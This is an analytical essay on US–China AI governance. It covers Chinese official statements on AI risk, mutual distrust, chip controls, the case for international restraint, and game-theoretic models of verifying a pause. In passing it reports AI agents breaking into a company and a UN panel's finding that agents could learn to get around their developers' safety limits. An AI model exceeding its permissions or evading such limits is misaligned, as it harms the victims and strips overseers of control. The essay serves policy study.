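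### The Qiushi essay and other statements about shared risk

In mid-November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually strong warning under the name Qing Yuan. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026) said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It warned that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals people did not expect and might even threaten human survival, and it said that no country could handle such risks alone.

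The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. It recommends starting with subjects that are not politically sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It calls for red lines and for keeping AI under human control, but proposes no limit on training frontier models. It also blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls that have damaged trust between the major powers.

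According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Eleven days later, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) republished the first part, including the sentence about human survival, so the editors had at least not backed away from it. The passage on export controls was in a later part, so its omission is weak evidence that Beijing had softened its position on them.

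Chinese scholars say similar things in more detail. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists loss of control over advanced AI among the risks that neither country can deal with alone, and suggests that the two see themselves as "co-risk bearers". Xiao Qian writes in the same publication that many experts on both sides have similar worries. It also describes 14 rounds of unofficial talks between Tsinghua and Brookings since 2019.

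These scholars work at a prominent state university and have reasons to support their government's position, but they sometimes depart from it, which makes them more believable. In September, for example, Xiao criticized Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda for the renewed talks. Still, agreement among scholars doesn't show that decision-makers agree with them.

An official text is good evidence of what people in China can safely say in public. A Chinese scientist or regulator who warns about losing control of AI can now quote the Party's journal, which may help them in arguments at home. Comparing texts over time can show which concerns are gaining official attention. But a text that omits the drawbacks of safety cannot show how leaders would choose if safety meant giving up the chance to catch up with America.

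Other countries will learn more from how the Chinese government treats its own companies. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which sounds close to the process that the Qiushi essay warns about. If regulators imposed conditions that slowed that work, they would be giving up some speed for safety. Allowing it without conditions would make the essay much less credible.

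Talks can also provide evidence, even when neither side trusts the other. Sheehan argues that American officials shouldn't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously". But a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought about the risk and tried to build safeguards. This gives the Americans some confidence in what Chinese officials understand, even if their intentions remain uncertain.

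### Why Chinese officials and scholars distrust the United States

*Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a widespread belief in China that American talk about AI security hides an intention to contain China's development. The Fudan analysts apply this suspicion to a June 2026 report in which Anthropic called on leading labs in several countries to slow down or pause together, if they could verify that the others were doing so. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing three days before the report and released two new models five days after it. The company forbids the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, but the analysts think these limits mainly protect people in the United States. They cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations.

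They conclude that a pause might become "a rhetorical tool in state competition". Much of their evidence concerns commercial motives, and Americans such as Sacks and Sam Altman have made similar accusations. Amodei's own words better support the claim that Anthropic wants to contain China. In the same September essay, he asked for China's cooperation and said that the United States should slow China's progress, according to The New Indian Express' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the American appeals for a slowdown a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, as CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports.

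This objection can also arise without anyone acting in bad faith, because America would stay ahead if both countries stopped at the same time. In Global Times' *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Xin Qiang of Fudan University says that AI governance should not become a tool "to lock in existing technological advantages". Even someone in Beijing who accepts that the danger is real could therefore see a freeze that looks fair in Washington as leaving China permanently in second place.

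Some Americans have the opposite suspicion. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down" (The Week). Cammack fears a slowdown that only America adopts, while the Chinese critics worry that China would join one before it has caught up.

China has stronger grounds for its complaint about chip controls, because the United States openly says that it wants to slow China down. A Council on Foreign Relations podcast describes the goal as slowing Chinese innovation, particularly innovation that would help the Chinese military. But Chinese officials can't tell from the controls alone whether Washington wants to limit a military threat or to keep China weaker in general.

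Doubts about whether American promises will last also have some basis. Werbach describes how the Trump administration rolled back Biden's work on AI governance, narrowed international work on AI safety, and abandoned Biden's Diffusion Rule, which was meant to delay Chinese frontier AI. Policy can change within one administration too. The Fudan analysts note that Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, but the National Security Agency was reportedly still using its Mythos model in April. The government banned Anthropic's newest models in June and reversed part of the ban within weeks.

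Inspectors could not stop a new president from openly ending an agreement, because there would be no cheating for them to find. An act of Congress would last longer than a presidential order, because one person cannot undo it alone. Each government could also promise only what it has its own reasons to keep doing, such as keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

Sun, writing in the report by Xiao and colleagues, is less worried about changes of president. He concludes that both parties see a need to keep talking to China, because Biden's officials held the Geneva talks and Trump, after meeting Xi in 2025, also said he would continue cooperation on AI. He may be right about contact, which has been more stable than specific policies, though the governments went more than two years after Geneva without another official AI dialogue.

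Xiao also thinks the two countries understand trust differently. Western security policy uses rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomacy tends to treat trust as a condition for cooperating at all. If so, American negotiators might offer inspections as a first step towards trust while Chinese ones see them as something only trusted partners should ask for. This is a broad generalization, and the nuclear statement shows that China will sometimes make agreements when trust is low. Xiao, too, favours limited technical cooperation without waiting for trust.

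### The security dilemma and the example of chip controls

A country that feels unsafe may take a step to protect itself. Its rival can't be sure the step is defensive, so it responds with a step of its own, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. Both can end up less safe even if neither wanted a conflict. The political theorist John Herz called this the security dilemma.

AI makes the problem worse because the same chips can train a model that designs medicines or one that attacks power stations. Neither government can judge the other's intentions from its hardware.

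The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to keep China's military from catching up. The first package of controls drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, and later ones added more technologies and changed the performance limits, according to The Cairo Review. American officials could see a new round as closing a loophole in a defensive policy. In China, the repeated rounds strengthened the belief that Washington wanted to hold the country back, a complaint 青原 made in Qiushi.

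China has been building up its own supply of AI chips. Tang reports that by the middle of 2026, it had opened its first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 chips, and its computing power for AI was 2.8 times what it was a year earlier. Chinese officials can reasonably see this as protection against a supplier that might cut them off, while Americans can just as reasonably see a military rival catching up. McGuire warns that a smaller gap would make it easier for China to threaten the United States with AI, so he wants tighter controls.

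The same pattern has spread beyond chips. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism". The United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on security grounds. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao, who describes these events, fears a cycle of escalation that could undermine the talks between the two governments.

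Even well-intended safety measures can add to distrust. In 2026, Anthropic gave about 150 organizations in 15 countries access to Claude Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their software. MacCarthy and Schonander note that none of them was Chinese and that Amodei refused a request from a Chinese think tank. An American official could see this as a sensible refusal to give a rival a hacking tool. A Chinese official could worry that Americans now had a tool for breaking into Chinese banks that the banks couldn't use to test their own defences.

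The security dilemma explains only part of the conflict. It assumes both countries mainly want to be safe. If China instead wanted to dominate others, loosening chip controls would help it do so. Some of the disagreement also comes from conflicting goals rather than misunderstanding. America wants to stay ahead and China wants to catch up, so the controls would harm China's plans even if its leaders fully believed Washington's explanation for them.

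McGuire wants to make China afraid enough to accept an agreement with modest limits on both countries. He proposes widening the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24 months, so that Beijing sees American AI as a profound risk to its security. He thinks China would comply with the agreement because it would fear detection and punishment. The security dilemma suggests that a frightened government might instead spend more on chips and copy more American work.

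Some of McGuire's own evidence supports that prediction. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Strategists who think this way would probably be most suspicious of an agreement when America was far ahead. McGuire also argues that nuclear talks became productive only because of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but that crisis frightened both governments, while a large American lead would mostly frighten China.

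Governments can avoid some of these reactions by choosing measures that protect them without weakening the other side. Sheehan suggests sharing a technique even with an adversary if it would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against using safety talks to press China to give up open models, because Beijing would see that as a hidden attempt to make its companies less competitive.

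Accidents are harder to plan for, because a government that distrusts its rival may mistake a malfunction for an attack. Xiao warns that officials might have little time or information to tell the difference before retaliating. OpenAI's agents broke into an American company in July, and a Chinese open model from Z.ai reportedly helped contain them. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, OpenAI would have had to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the break-in.

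## The argument that restraint has to be international

The case for international limits starts from the fact that an AI system built in one country can do damage in another. It has four premises:

1. Some harms from advanced AI would cross borders wherever developers built the system.
2. One country's restraint does not remove those harms while others continue.
3. Joint restraint would leave each state better off than a race.
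4. States can achieve such restraint.

People who make this argument agree with Scott Bessent that if one country stops alone, others will carry on. He concludes that America should keep going, while they conclude that countries should slow down or stop together. Whether rivals can reach and keep an agreement is a separate and hard question, but it only matters if the other three premises hold.

### Who makes the argument

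Leaders of countries other than the United States and China rely mostly on the claim that AI's risks cross borders. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The call asks companies to test models before release, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance. It does not ask anyone to slow down. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed because "these risks cross borders", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

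In November, the Paris Call for AI safety and security stated that no state, company or international organization "can solely manage all these risks". Six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Developers promised to allow outside testing and to build ways to shut down their models. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

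Finland, Norway, Canada and the Netherlands back both texts, while the United States and China have signed neither. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* notes that Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the September list, though France then hosted the Paris meeting and the British and Japanese leaders took part. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Britain wants to make AI a main focus of its 2027 G20 presidency, while Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Brazil's president called for regulation of AI and large technology companies in his UN speech.

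The claim that one country cannot restrain AI alone matters most to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want a treaty that covers every country.

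Rendall and colleagues put most weight on the dangers of racing. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, a September 2026 report from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, does the same. The think tank argues that the two governments need a shared interest in keeping control of AI but do not need to trust each other. It infers that Beijing would have a selfish reason to cooperate, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It wants the two sides to start discussing how to pace AI, but does not expect a treaty.

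Others are more hopeful about an agreement. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) says that a shared instinct for self-preservation may be enough to bring rivals together. *Red Lines*, an international appeal, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, but they have not done so with less than four weeks left.

### Resilience as an alternative to restraint

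The premise about borders is much easier to accept for cyberattacks and engineered viruses than for lost jobs. In the Hugging Face break-in, the attacker and the victim were both American, but the agents worked over the internet and could have attacked a company anywhere. The UN's scientific panel on AI examined the incident and, according to Lianhe Zaobao, concluded that on current trends agents could learn to recognize their developers' safety limits and get around them. It did not predict a serious loss of control. Its remedies include restricting agents' tools, recording what they do and building a way to cut them off, all of which a country could require at home.

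Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think the pace of its effects depends more on people and organizations than on the models. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Examples include repairing weak software and spotting disease outbreaks early. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case when many proposals focused on changing how companies develop and release models. The damage from an attack from abroad depends partly on the target country's defences, which its government can improve without a rival's consent.

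There is good evidence that institutions slow the adoption of AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes safety-critical fields where the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Failures like that give hospitals good reason to wait. But slow adoption protects people from bad products much better than from attacks, because an attacker doesn't need the target to adopt anything. OpenAI's agents didn't need Hugging Face to approve them, buy them or train its staff to use them.

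Resilience also needs political support, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Resilience takes time to build as well, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. They object mainly when people make preserving the status quo a goal in itself.

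The choice between the two approaches depends on how soon AI can improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that it can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote in their tests. If AI remains unable to do such research for some years, better defences may deal with most of the danger. Otherwise, defenders could face systems that improve faster than anyone can repair software, and would need limits on the systems themselves. A government that does not know which will happen has reason to improve its defences and also seek limits on AI systems.

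### How far one country's rules reach

Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of these programmes could afford to train a frontier model today, but two are enough for a race. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, writes in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* that rival companies keep each other from slowing down, as do rival countries.

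The leading country can still do a great deal alone to delay dangerous AI, partly because its rivals learn from its models. Scher and colleagues' six-month figure covers only the time a Chinese company might take to catch up with American ones. Progress beyond that point would be slower without American work to copy, so an American pause could delay the most dangerous systems by more than six months.

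American rules also cover the companies most likely to build such a system first. The Center for American Progress suspects that Beijing worries less about its own labs than about an American one rushing out a model under pressure from investors. Requiring these companies to monitor automated research would make them safer for as long as the rule lasted, whatever China did, while a pause would mostly postpone the danger.

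Safety methods can spread as well. The Center for American Progress wants America and China to publish their research on aligning and controlling models. It thinks America might gain even if China published nothing, because Chinese labs could build American methods into the open models they release. Rendall and colleagues also think joint safety research might succeed where limits on AI fail, since whoever reached superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it.

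Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* against waiting for a global agreement, which he says would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He thinks the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. That is a good reason to start with domestic enforcement, but European law has little power over a Chinese lab that does no business in Europe, and prosecutors usually act after the harm is done.

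The premise is therefore true, but it is a poor excuse for the United States to do nothing. It matters much more for a country such as Kenya, which would be almost no safer if it banned frontier AI at home.

### When joint restraint is better than a race

Whether a government would gain from joint restraint depends on its chance of winning a race and on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose winning would be as good for a country as losing would be bad, joint restraint would leave things as they are, and racing adds a 10% chance of a catastrophe for everyone. With even odds, the gain and loss cancel out, so any risk of catastrophe makes joint restraint better. A country that is 90% sure of winning would still gain from racing, unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about seven times as bad as losing. If it puts the risk at 1%, the catastrophe would have to be about 80 times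 as bad.

These figures are invented, but they show why a government that is confident of winning and doubts the danger sees little to gain from joint restraint. Trump, for example, thinks America is at least a year ahead and has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. Most people would consider extinction far more than seven times as bad as losing a technological race, so someone who accepts that estimate should usually prefer joint restraint, even if their country is ahead.

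The calculation leaves out the benefits of AI that restraint would delay. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, mentioned treatments for cancer and dementia when he joined the Paris meeting. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and they think it might have to last for decades.

Kapoor and colleagues give an example that suggests a reply. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If trials are the bottleneck, researchers could spend a one-year slowdown testing drugs that existing models had already helped to find, and new treatments would be delayed by less than a year. This reply works for a short slowdown, but over decades patients would miss cures that only better models could have found.

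### Who would hold the power

A global regime strong enough to stop superintelligence could also be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of two members, the United States and China, and allow sanctions against countries that refused to join. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. They concede that this creates some ways for authoritarian power to grow, but they think the risk is smaller than on the present course.

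In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan had raised a related worry that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. The inspectors and sanctions would then remain in place without the danger that was meant to justify them.

The best reply is that a race concentrates power too. According to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described "an extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few companies and individuals. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States. A body that can inspect laboratories but owns no chips and builds no models would be much less dangerous than either outcome. The worry is a much stronger objection to a two-country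 council controlling the world's chips than to shared tests and incident reports.

Trump objects to giving international bodies any such authority. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and compared people who warn about AI to those who warned about climate change (Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*). He also refused to "stifle growth" of AI, which he thought would be bigger than the industrial revolution.

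A treaty limits what a government may do, but only if the government agrees to it. Foreign AI can also threaten a country's sovereignty. Runaway agents from a Chinese lab inside an American power grid, for example, would interfere with the United States without its consent. American leaders could prevent some of this interference by getting China to accept limits, but they would have to accept some in return. OpenAI's more practical reply, described in diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius*, is that the United States can shape global standards by leading the work on them, and that a patchwork of conflicting rules may develop around it if it stays away.

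Trump's government has still taken some part in international coordination on AI. Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, although the United States did not sign, and two days after the UN speech Trump agreed with Xi on a channel for AI incidents. He seems to object less to an agreement between two powerful leaders than to an institution in which 190 other countries have a say.

### Whether limits would freeze the present order

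Chinese critics worry that joint limits would keep China in second place. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, China Daily compared the cooperation that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk support to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Qi (2026) reports in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Chinese experts see both American calls for a slowdown and American refusals of a moratorium as ways of containing China. One of them, Ma Jihua, doubts that any company will really slow down. He says they "all want others to slow down while they keep running" in Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), which reprints the interviews.

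These critics do not deny the danger. On the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body warned that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement. The editorial said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reports that a Global Times editorial argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control. Beijing's complaint is mostly about who writes the rules and whether they also bind American companies.

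Chinese state television set two conditions for talks in late August. It said both sides should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington should first show that the rules work on its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the second condition is closer to being met than it sounds. American officials have already delayed releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting Chinese open models from their testing framework, and Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028.

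Countries without frontier companies have more than one worry. The September call says that stricter oversight should not widen the gap in countries' ability to benefit from AI, and it asks for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, is concerned about depending on others for computing power. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, she compares computing power to essential supplies that a country must be able to count on in a crisis, and says this has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI. A country like hers might accept a ban on building superintelligence but still oppose a rule that left it unable to run hospitals or defend its networks without American permission.

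Whether a limit on AI preserves the leading country's advantage depends on the kind of limit. A freeze that starts everywhere on the same day would keep countries in their current order, but a common ceiling on capability would let countries below it keep improving while the leader waits. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty, so an American could reject it for the opposite reason to a Chinese critic, who might object that it preserves that lead.

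Sharing the benefits of AI would also help. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which an assembly of Nobel laureates issued in July, combines restraint in the most destabilizing uses of AI with arrangements to share its benefits. Poorer countries might fairly ask for guaranteed access to models before they give up the right to build their own. Even without limits, they would probably fall further behind, because each new frontier model costs more to train.

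### Ozone, climate and nuclear agreements

GCSP lists ozone, climate and nuclear weapons as threats that rivals have tackled jointly, but AI resembles each in different ways. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A few companies made most of them, just as a few companies now make frontier models and advanced chips, but the chemical companies could sell substitutes, and nobody has a harmless substitute for a more capable model. Like fossil fuels, AI is useful to almost every industry, which tempts each country to leave restraint to others. However, a government that loses control of its own AI could suffer at once, whereas the harm from its carbon emissions spreads slowly across the world. AI's military value makes it most like nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, the kind of unequal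 order that critics of AI limits fear, and promised the rest help with civilian nuclear power, an early form of benefit-sharing. But models are harder to track than uranium because anyone with a copy can make another, and Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

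## How rivals can cooperate without trusting each other

A government can make a deal with a rival it distrusts if the rival would gain little by cheating, or if the government would find out in time to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their nuclear weapons on this basis while preparing for war with each other.

### A game with two countries

Two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI development or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a country, on an invented scale.

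| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country restrains | 10 | 0 |
| The country races | 8 | 4 |

Suppose two rival countries do best when both restrain, getting 10 each, and get 4 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing, so a country may race out of fear even if it has no wish to get ahead. If p is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p. Restraint is worth more than racing only if p is above 2/3.

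Early warning lowers that threshold, even if the rival is no more trustworthy than before. A country that notices soon enough that its rival is racing can limit the damage, which might make restraining alone worth 3 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 3 + 7p, and it makes sense if p is at least 1/3.

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, perhaps because the winner could dominate the loser. Each country then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. No amount of trust is enough, because even a country that is certain its rival will hold back would gain by racing.

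Detection can solve this problem. Suppose both countries promise restraint, and each will go back to racing if it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats gets 12 if it goes unnoticed and 4 if it is caught. With a 1/4 chance of detection, cheating is worth 12 × 3/4 + 4 × 1/4 = 10 on average, the same as keeping the promise. Inspectors could miss three out of four violations and still remove the gain from cheating. They would need to catch more if the payoff from racing alone were larger. If it were 28 instead of 12, they would need to catch three out of four.

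People who disagree about racing often have different payoffs in mind. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma, which they think describes how supporters of racing see the situation, and then change two of the payoffs. They lower the value of both countries racing, because a race makes catastrophe more likely. They also lower the value of one country racing alone to that of mutual restraint, because the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate. Rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and it could lose control of its own AI.

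They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but only barely. With their payoffs, restraint does as well as racing only if a country is certain that its rival will show restraint too. If there is any doubt, racing is still slightly better. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that one country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They also note that if human extinction is much worse than a rival's victory, restraint could be the better choice even against a rival that races.

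### How long a follower needs to catch up

Detecting cheating only helps if it happens before the cheater is too far ahead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, adds time to a game much like the one above and works out how long rivals have to detect cheating.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower improves through its own research, which depends on its chips and on how good its AI models already are, and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the gap narrows.

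For a simpler example, imagine a follower that is 30 units behind and gains five units a month, one from its own research and four from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would need at a constant speed, because diffusion weakens as the gap closes. After six months it is about nine units behind and gaining about two a month. Gan's formula for the catch-up time in this case is T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where T is in months, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. Here δ is 4/30 and u is 4, so T is about 12.

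The full model lets research speed up as AI improves, and there too a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, twice as long as Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company might need. However, Gan takes both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project as inputs, then calculates that the follower must get 81% of its initial progress from diffusion for both to be true. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

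If China does rely on American work that heavily, the United States could stop for longer than its lead suggests before China caught up. It could also gain more time by protecting that work. In the model, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. But one may be much harder to halve than the other, and Gan does not estimate what either would cost.

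### Why the response window shrinks

Gan then imagines that both countries agree to a 36-month pause, starting when the leader has a model that can automate machine learning engineering. Both continue safety research, but neither makes its models more capable.

If the follower secretly restarts, the leader needs to notice and restart before the follower catches up. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart. In the main example, the leader can restart at once, so the window is 12 months at the beginning of the pause.

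The window shrinks because both countries keep getting more chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. Although the gap between the two countries' AI models stays the same, a secret programme that starts later has more chips to work with and closes that gap sooner.

When inspectors have less time to detect cheating, they have to monitor more intensively. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and a race 1.0. The method that gave 1/4 in the simple game gives 32% here as the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If inspectors have half as much time, the countries need twice as much monitoring to keep the chance at 32%.

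Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by cooperating, and neither will accept monitoring that uses up more than that. The table, calculated from Gan's figures, shows how much of the gain the necessary monitoring would use up.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Share of the gain spent on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 57% |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 67% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 80% |
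| 18 | 7.1 months | 97% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 120% |

The cost reaches 100% at month 18.9, when the window is just under seven months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold to month 31.8. By then so little of the pause would remain that a country that cheated could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not make an agreement, because from the first day monitoring would cost more than the whole gain from cooperating. Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader responds slowly. It holds only to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and to month 10.9 if it needs two.

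An agreement can include terms that make it last longer. If both countries commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. The model also implies that a limit on buying chips would help, since growing compute shortens the time cooperation lasts. The five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed would probably need several such terms.

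Deterrence of this kind makes cheating unprofitable but does not prevent it. If the chance of detection is 32%, a country that cheats anyway will escape detection about two times out of three. Cutting that to one time in ten would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what either country gains from cooperating. A government that expects its rival to cheat only when cheating is profitable can therefore accept much lighter inspections than one that thinks its rival would cheat even at a loss.

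### Rivals that are closer together

An agreement is harder to keep when the follower has as many chips as the leader. If the follower is still six months behind but relies only on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could never agree at the original cost of monitoring, but they could at least begin an agreement if monitoring cost half as much.

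If the two rivals are equally capable, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. Cooperation is then possible only if a cheater needs a large lead to do anything decisive. It lasts until month 12.4 if the required lead is 12 months, but never starts if six months is enough.

These results seem to support McGuire's advice that the United States should widen its lead before it negotiates. But the follower also has to want the deal. Gan's main example assumes that each country would get half the control over AI if they raced. Cooperation holds only until month 10.8 if the leader would get 55%, and only until month 2.9 if it would get 60%. A follower that expects a small share has less to protect and more to gain by cheating. A wider lead would probably both lengthen the response window and raise the leader's expected share. The model does not connect these two effects, so it cannot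 show which would matter more.

### What the model assumes

Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and acknowledges that no evidence shows how much governments value survival or control over AI. Two other important inputs come from the AI Futures Project, an 18-month period of rapid progress at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe during it. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrinks as well, cooperation may end at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

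The agreement game assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if both race, while Gan's simulations give 2.3% and 80%. With the simulated risks, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than resume racing when the other country cheats. Its threat to race becomes believable only once safety research has made a race more survivable, so cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Any agreement that relies on the threat of a renewed race has this problem, because the fear of racing that gives governments a reason to agree also makes the threat less believable.

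The model also counts being overtaken as a defeat, even if the leader later recovers. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the start and passes the paused leader. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the highest level of capability first, in month 39.6. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating. The model does not include false alarms, which could restart a race between two countries that had both complied with the agreement.

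The 18.9-month figure is therefore no guide to how long a real treaty would last. The shrinking window is a more reliable result because it appears in every version in which the countries have any time to respond, and it depends mainly on the reasonable assumption that they keep adding chips during a pause.

### When slowing down alone can add to the danger

Gan also simulates what happens if only the leader slows down. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% when both countries race, but falls to 29% if the leader pauses for the first 12 months to do safety research.

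Other rules make things worse. One slows the leader whenever its monthly risk would pass a ceiling. Another makes the leader's researchers use older models, similar to the delay that Amodei wants the law to require. If the leader were the only country developing AI, the first rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the second would lower it to 68%. If the follower is racing, the first raises the global chance to 97% and the second raises it to 87%.

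Both rules cause most of their delay late, when models are most capable and dangerous. The follower then has time to catch up with the leader, and the follower's safety knowledge grows only half as fast as the leader's does at full speed. With a pause at the start, the delay comes while models are weaker, and the leader learns more about safety before it builds the strongest ones.

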